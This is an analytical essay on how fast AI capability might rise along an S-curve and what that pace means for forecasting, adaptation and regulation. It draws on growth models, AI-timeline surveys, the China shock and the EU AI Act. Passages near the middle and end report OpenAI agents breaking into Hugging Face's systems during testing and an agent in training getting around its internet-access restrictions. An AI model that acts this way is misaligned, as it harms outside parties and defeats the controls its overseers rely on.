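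In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Output grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a fourth mode brought a similar acceleration, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first has a noticeable effect on growth in 2041, and by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

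Hanson doesn't think growth this fast could go on for long. Even twenty doublings at two years each would take only forty years, and he expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most. His account is therefore compatible with a very dramatic S-curve. With a doubling time of two years, the world economy would double five times in a decade. At its present pace, five doublings would take about a century.

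The evidence for this is thin. Hanson had 54 estimates of world output to cover two million years, and only two changes from one economic mode to another. He added the growth of animal brains over the last 550 million years as an earlier mode, but brain size isn't economic output. Nobody recorded output for most of those two million years, so Hanson relied on figures that the economist Brad De Long derived from population estimates, the earliest of which were inferred from genetics.

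Small changes to the model also have a big effect on the forecast. Hanson's simpler version, which adds up four modes instead of blending three, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. It gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years. Hanson wrote in his May 2000 summary that the next doubling time might be measured in weeks, then changed this to days in the December 2000 version.

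The history of growth may not consist of separate modes. Cold Takes notes that continuous acceleration could also explain why modern growth is so much faster. Hanson tested one smooth alternative, a hyperbola. It fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%, and reached infinity in 2004.

More recent growth counts against Hanson's preferred version. He thought the world was in the middle of a slow transition, with the doubling time falling from about 15 years to 6.3. The doubling time has instead risen to about 20 years.

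*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and generalized this into a law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society often disagree less about the technology than about how to interpret history. Crawford and Hanson, for example, both start from the transitions to farming and industry, but Crawford asks how long people took to replace the old technology, while Hanson asks how fast the economy grew once they had.

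### A century in a decade

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse try to show what such a change would be like to live through. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they ask the reader to imagine that everything people discovered, invented and argued for between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925.

People would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and walk on the moon in mid-1929. If political events sped up as well, the Second World War would last about seven months, and thirty colonies would become independent within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier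 decision.

If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the danger is that some things wouldn't speed up, such as how fast people think, learn and talk. They suggest imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions have fixed schedules too. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, and in 2020 it held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. At ten times the normal pace, that month would contain most of a year's technological progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also points out that political terms usually last years. A four-year term would cover forty years of developments, so a president elected in the era of the first transatlantic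 flights could be dealing with nuclear missiles before the term ended. Generations would also stay the same length, so a child born at the start of the decade would be ten at the end of it, and every adult would have started school before it began.

On an S-curve, the pace would also vary. If a century of progress took place over the middle decade of a curve with a ten-year transition width, the first and last years of that decade would each bring about six years of progress, and the year around the midpoint would bring about 14.

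MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Their main reason is that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, whereas AI's would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued until it matched the human total. But discoveries could grow much more slowly than effort because ideas become harder to find and experiments take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than particle physics or drug development.

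The comparison with the 20th century has another weakness. Many of the listed developments, including national electricity grids, nuclear power and high-yield crops, changed the world only after people had built and adopted them on a large scale. If adoption stays slow, many of the changes that institutions would have to deal with will also come later. The thought experiment works best for inventions that a small group can use almost at once, such as a new cyberweapon, and less well for changes that need millions of people to take part.

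The heads of two leading AI companies have made similar comparisons. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "compressed 21st century" in which AI helps biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. His claim is narrower than MacAskill and Moorhouse's because it mainly concerns biology and medicine. As Crawford notes, Amodei also expects physical reality, missing data, the complexity of some problems and social constraints to limit what intelligence can achieve.

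Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* in 2025 that the change would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. By the dates in the table, it would then take about 19 years. Both men lead companies that benefit if people believe such forecasts, and neither gives a way to measure whether his comparison has come true.

### Is ten years long enough to adapt?

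The growth of American imports from China roughly followed a steep S-curve, so it is a useful test of whether ten years is enough time to retrain, move house or pass a law. Imports rose rapidly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the competition they brought levelled off around 2010.

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They used each area's existing industries to estimate its exposure to Chinese imports. A town that made furniture, for instance, faced much more Chinese competition than one that made aircraft. Changes in American demand might also have raised imports, so the economists used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China's growing capacity.

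For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment over the period. Few people left the affected areas, and more of the people living there stopped working or claimed government benefits. Economists had generally expected workers to move to other places or industries.

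*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by the same three economists, found that employment and income per person in the areas most exposed to Chinese competition were still lower in 2019 than they would have been without it, almost a decade after the competition had levelled off.

These studies compare areas with one another, so they can't show how much the whole country lost or how much shoppers gained from cheaper goods. The government did little to help, and a better-funded response might have worked. AI could be easier to adapt to if its effects were spread thinly across the country instead of falling on a few towns. It could also be harder, because AI may be replacing people in the other occupations that workers who lose their jobs could have moved to.

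As tractors spread, markets and institutions did keep up, at least with the technology. In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the farmers who said their tractors were profitable had already taken on more land, an average of about 120 acres each. In North and South Dakota, 44% of tractor buyers had done so. Contractors began to supply tractors to farms that had none. Horse advocates complained that local banks would accept a tractor as security for a loan but not a horse.

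Those changes helped people who bought tractors more than people who lost work because of them. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the labour of at least 1.7 million workers a year, and that the country had about a million fewer farms as a result. Tractors also freed land that had grown feed for horses. Farmers could use it to produce more food, which almost certainly pushed down prices and added to farm hardship between the world wars.

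The China shock differed from the spread of tractors mainly in how much time people had to adjust. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) estimate that Chinese competition caused the loss of between 2.0 and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. Tractors replaced the labour of only somewhat fewer workers, but did so over about 50 years instead of 12. Over fifty years, many farmers can keep working until they retire while their children find other jobs, whereas most of the people affected by a ten-year change are still in the middle of their working lives.

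## Which timescales matter for forecasting and policy

"AI timelines" usually refers to a single date, such as the year when AI will match human experts. Two forecasters can agree on that date but disagree about the other things a government needs to know to prepare for a ten-year S-curve: how long the steep part will last, how fast AI will improve in the steepest year, how much warning there will be before a particular danger, and how long the government's own institutions take to respond.

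### Five quantities and the decisions that depend on them

| Quantity | Meaning | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | when the steep part begins | when to start building a power plant |
| Transition width | time from 10% to 90% of the rise | whether to retrain workers or wait for them to retire |
| Peak yearly rate | improvement in the steepest year | how often to repeat a safety test |
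| Warning time | time between a recognisable sign and a dangerous threshold | whether an emergency measure can work |
| Response lag | time an institution needs to notice, decide and act | how early to propose a law |

The start date matters most for anything that takes years to build. Suppose a power plant takes six years to build. If a utility waits until AI is a tenth of the way up a ten-year curve, the rise will be about 60% complete when the plant opens. If the utility builds early and the rise comes a decade late, it will have an expensive plant with too few customers.

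For retraining, the width of the S-curve matters more. Tractors spread slowly enough for many farmers to keep working until they retired. If AI's climb takes ten years, a three-year course takes up almost a third of it, and AI may reach the occupation students are training for before they graduate.

The peak rate determines how quickly a safety test goes out of date. Suppose a company treats a test result as valid until capability has doubled. The result lasts about six years if capability grows by 12% a year, but five and a half months at the steepest point of the curve on which capability rises a millionfold.

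Warning time depends on the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous and on which sign people are watching for. If AI on the same curve becomes dangerous at a thousand times its starting capability, halfway up in orders of magnitude, an alarm that goes off at a tenth of that level gives about 19 months' warning. One that goes off at a hundredth gives about three years and eight months.

Whether that is enough depends on how long governments take to respond. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and companies will not have to meet its main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. If a government proposed a similar law when AI was at the 10% point of the millionfold curve, AI would be about 2,600 times as capable by the time the law applied. For the law to be in force when AI reached the dangerous level, the government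 would have to propose it when AI was about a five-hundredth as capable, which probably wouldn't yet alarm most voters.

Companies can act much faster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found a week later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August, about five weeks after the attack, the company said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. That is quick compared with passing a law, but the attack ended before OpenAI knew about it.

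Governments have little control over when the steep part of the S-curve starts, but they can shorten their response time by drafting emergency laws, deciding who may order a halt, and training inspectors beforehand.

### Most forecasts only give a date

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. Under its demanding definition, an AGI system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as a person, and outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.

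The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065.

The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 measure how unsure the experts are about when AGI will arrive, not how long the transition will take. Someone who expected AGI to arrive overnight could give the same dates. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI will follow a ten-year S-curve, but is as unsure of its midpoint as the experts are of AGI's date. If she averages all the curves she considers possible, the average curve takes about 50 years to go from 10% to 90%, and its steepest year accounts for only about 2% of the total rise. A government that planned around this average would prepare for a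 much slower change than any the forecaster considers possible.

Date forecasts can also imply a yearly rate of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert answer was 3.4 hours, and the median expert date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so these answers imply that task length will double about once every two and a half to three years. METR's measurements had been doubling every few months. The superforecasters' answers, 3.5 hours and 2028, imply a doubling time of between ten and twenty months.

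The panel may not have intended to forecast such a sharp slowdown, because the median answers to two questions can come from different people. But the first forecast looked doubtful even before the survey closed, because on 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes.

The experts on the panel also gave, on average, a 24% chance that AI's importance by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to that of the rise of humans. The combined 35% is higher than the panel's chance of AGI by 2039. Some experts therefore seem to expect an enormous change before AI meets the definition of AGI, so the date of AGI isn't a reliable guide to when the steep part of the S-curve begins.

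The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revises its forecasts several times a year. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", which a leading AI company would find more useful than its entire staff of human programmers. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster progress on METR's tasks and the growing usefulness of coding agents.

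A few months earlier, the AI Futures Project had moved its dates in the other direction. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to AI research. Because these forecasts can shift by years within a few months, their dates are a poor basis for a law that will take years to pass.

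METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises one source of this instability. The AI Futures model has a setting for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's researcher preferred a model with fewer settings. That model predicts only a date and, according to the research note, doesn't cover what happens after AI can do the research itself.

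By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project had added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue. To the group's surprise, both gave dates close to the one based on time horizons. The agreement is some reassurance, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

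The same update also clarified that the dates are now forecasts of what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Previously, some members of the group had made this assumption and others had not. The condition matters when someone uses such a date to argue about a slowdown, because the forecast applies only if there isn't one.

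### A few forecasts ask how long it lasts

The AI Futures Project is unusual in forecasting duration as well as a date. It estimates the time from the automated coder to superintelligence, which it defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that this takes less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three years. Lifland's own estimates are 30% and 60%. He raised the second figure mainly because the model leaves out AI's ability to automate chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

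Lifland was far less certain of the date than of the duration. In December 2025 he gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would exist by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. Someone with his views should put less effort into choosing the right year to act and more into preparing to act quickly in any year.

His estimates still leave a 40% chance that the passage takes more than three years or never finishes. In the model's central case, if only judgement about which experiments to run improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. The group later accounted for the time it takes to train each new system, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

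Much of this forecasting rests on judgement. Brendan Halstead, who made the forecasts with Kokotajlo and Lifland, adjusted the model's results by hand in the AI Futures Project's summer update. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts, in case AI research has delays that aren't in the model. He also capped this period at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on speed than on dates, and in December 2025 he didn't expect much new evidence about speed within a year.

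In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, casens (2021) asked how long after a weak form of AGI the first superintelligent AI would arrive. In October 2025, the estimate from 332 forecasters was 32.6 months. The displayed range ran from about nine months to more than eleven years, so it included both a takeoff too fast for most laws to be passed in time and a decade-long climb.

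Metaculus's forecasts don't fit together well. In the same month, its forecasters expected weakly general AI in September 2027. Adding 32.6 months gives superintelligence in about June 2030. But the site's forecasters expected the first general AI system, under a stricter standard, only in June 2033, three years after the implied date for superintelligence. Different people answered the questions, and medians don't have to add up, so forecasters need to estimate the length of the transition directly, because a reader can't find it by subtracting one forecast date from another.

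### What a 16-month delay means

The EU's AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its duties for many high-risk systems. A later law delayed this by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

If AI time horizons double every four months, as several estimates from 2026 suggest, they grow 16-fold during a 16-month delay. At METR's older estimate of seven months, they grow about fivefold, and at its fastest estimate of 89 days, about 44-fold. The systems that exist at the end of the delay could therefore be very different depending on the doubling time.

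On an S-curve, the timing of a delay also matters. On the ten-year, millionfold curve, capability grows about 2.5-fold in the 16 months after the 10% point, 7.5-fold in the 16 months around the midpoint, and 1.8-fold in the 16 months after the 90% point. Legislators who postpone a rule near the midpoint therefore face much more uncertainty about what they will be regulating than those who postpone one near either end.

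None of these figures measures how much the delay increases risk. The Act classifies a system as high-risk by its use, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, while METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks. A program that ranks job applications may be years old, and the harm it does depends on how many people apply and how often it treats them unfairly. It could do just as much harm even if the best AI systems stopped improving, and a more capable replacement might make fewer mistakes.

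The delay also didn't cause the growth, because AI companies would have kept improving their systems in those 16 months whether or not the duties applied. Other laws, including those against discrimination, still covered the same decisions. The European Commission had argued for more time partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The factor of 16 is more useful as a warning that officials wrote the rules with one generation of AI in mind, and employers and banks may be using a very different one when the rules take effect.

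### Fixed dates and capability triggers

A rule can start on a fixed date or when AI reaches a measured level of capability. A fixed date is easy to enforce because nobody can dispute whether it has passed, and it tells companies how long they have to prepare. But legislators have to guess how capable AI will be by then. If they misjudge the timing by one year at the steepest part of the millionfold curve, AI will be about 4.5 times more or less capable than they expected. If AI stalls, companies pay for precautions they don't yet need.

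A trigger avoids this guess because it depends on actual progress. The AI Act already contains one. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Regulators can estimate that number before a model is finished, which gives them more warning than a test of the completed system. But software keeps getting more efficient, so models below a fixed threshold can become more capable every year. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, a model trained just below the threshold three years from now could do what would take about 16 times as much computing today.

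Testing capability directly solves that problem but introduces others. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used until May 2026, so a rule that applied at 40 hours might have taken effect late or not at all. Regulators may also be testing an older system than the one a company is using internally. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. A rule that applied only at release would have missed those six weeks of internal use, when a model can already be helping to build its successor.

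Also, a trigger only starts the response. If AI crosses a threshold and a regulator then needs a year to write guidance and hire inspectors, the rule comes a year late even if the test was perfect. On a steep curve, the threshold has to be well below the dangerous level, and officials have to know beforehand what they will do when AI reaches it.

Companies have used their own triggers. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" on its scale of cybersecurity danger in February 2026, and placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the next level, on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the second decision. A prepared company can tighten its security in seven months, but most legislatures need far longer to respond.

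A company can also change its own rule. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Competition is strongest during the steep part of the curve, when a pledge to pause would matter most.

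Legislators could combine the two kinds of rule by making a duty apply on a fixed date or when a system crosses a threshold, whichever comes first. The duty would then start protecting people sooner if progress outran the forecast, and no later than the fixed date if the test for the threshold failed. Legislators would still need a good test, but less would depend on it.

### Limiting the speed itself

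A government could regulate how fast AI capability rises as well as how high it gets. Ord lists several restrictions that the dangers of recursive self-improvement might justify, including a limit on how much capability may rise each month and compulsory pauses at set levels, but he doesn't argue for any of them. He more firmly suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would show whether the improvement loop was getting faster.

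The effect of a limit on monthly capability growth would depend heavily on where it was set. On the millionfold curve, capability grows by about 13% in its steepest month. A limit of 10% a month would affect only the middle half of the climb, measured in orders of magnitude, and would lengthen that part from about five years to six. A limit of 5% would affect almost four-fifths of the climb and lengthen that part from a little under ten years to more than 18. A regulator would need to choose the limit before anyone knew the shape of the curve.

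Enforcing the limit would be harder still. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is so wide that going from the bottom to the top at 10% a month would take about 20 months, so a regulator could not tell from this test whether a company had broken the limit in any particular month. Companies also improve their models in steps, so a developer that releases a model every six months would need a six-month allowance, which at 10% a month compounds to 77%. A 10% gain in time horizon also isn't equivalent to a 10% gain in efficiency or in the odds of winning at chess.

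Generation times would be easier to report, because a company knows when it started and finished training a model. But regulators couldn't use them to tell where progress will level off. Ord warns that small differences near the boundary between types of growth can lead to very different outcomes, and that measurements of intelligence are rough. He thinks this limits both regulation and companies' own tests.

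Limits on computing power may be more practical than limits on capability, since officials can count chips and monitor data centres. The AI Futures Project added training runs to its model partly to predict the effects of such policies. Those predictions will depend on how well more research labour can replace computing power, which researchers have not settled.

### The argument over slowing down

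In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

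Amodei has spoken of gaining an "extra year or two". If time horizons double every four months, they would otherwise grow eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. The value of that time depends on how people use it. Ord thinks AI-driven research would probably speed up the development of dangerous abilities more than it would speed up safety research, company deliberation or society's understanding. Slower development would help if those activities continued at their normal speed, but if they slowed equally, it would postpone the danger without reducing it.

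Ajeya Cotra argues in *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence) that the case for slowing down AI depends on how fast it would change physical technology. If AI would otherwise bring centuries of progress within a few years, a slowdown might give people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before dealing with that of 2200. If AI would only speed up research modestly, a slowdown would be much less useful.

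Companies' pauses in 2026 were much shorter than a year, and most followed security failures. In August, OpenAI took a two-week pause from training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. If time horizons double every four months, a company that pauses for two weeks forgoes only about 8% growth in them. Such a pause is useful mainly because it lets engineers fix a specific weakness before they continue.

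OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company was pausing all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. A pause this broad lowers the immediate danger but may interrupt safety researchers who need to study those models.

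Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models because of safety and security worries (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If each company can recognise a dangerous model and has reason to hold it back, coordination adds little. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any decision about release, which is evidence that companies can't always recognise a dangerous model before it does damage. Competition may also weaken their reasons to hold one back.

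President Trump opposed a slowdown more broadly. He promised never to "stifle" AI on the day that he and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). A few days earlier, he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

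The strongest practical reason to refuse a pause is that rivals might not stop. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis that puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. If American companies paused for a year and Chinese companies continued at the same speed, they would finish the year about five months ahead. Their lead would probably be smaller than that, because companies that follow the leader can copy its methods, and they would have less to copy during a pause. Still, the risk of losing the lead is why an extra year or two would require an international agreement, while a pause of a few weeks would not.

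### An early start and a gradual climb

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that many at OpenAI considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination. On an S-curve, this means accepting an earlier start in return for a wider curve with a lower peak rate.

Suppose a millionfold climb in capability would be five years wide if it started two years from now, but ten years wide if it started now. In the steepest year, capability would grow about 20-fold on the five-year curve and 4.5-fold on the ten-year curve. Starting now would also postpone the 90% point by three years, but people would have two fewer years to prepare before the climb began.

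Supporters of an early start gave two main reasons why it would make the climb more gradual. First, only a few companies were then at the frontier, so they could coordinate more easily than a larger group later. Second, if developers waited while chips kept improving and accumulating, they might suddenly apply a huge stock of unused computing power to AI. Using computing power as it became available would prevent such a jump.

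They also argued that a year during the climb is worth more than a year before it. Safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems only once those systems exist, and governments often regulate a technology only after they have seen its effects. Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that a slow takeoff would draw many more people into safety research and let them build on one another's results. They say it would also give competitors time to catch up, but they are unsure whether having many competitors is better overall.

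The argument assumes that companies can control how long the S-curve lasts by choosing when it starts. Critics replied that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. They also questioned the claim about computing power, because developers in 2023 could still spend much more on it. Starting early would then leave room for a large increase in computing power during the steep part of the curve, which the plan was meant to avoid.

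Later events favour the critics on that point. Four large American technology companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Epoch's measurements show that AI progress sped up after 2024. Neither fact shows how steep the climb would have been if it had started later. By late 2026, though, companies could no longer choose when to begin, so any further attempt to make the climb more gradual would have to slow development already under way.
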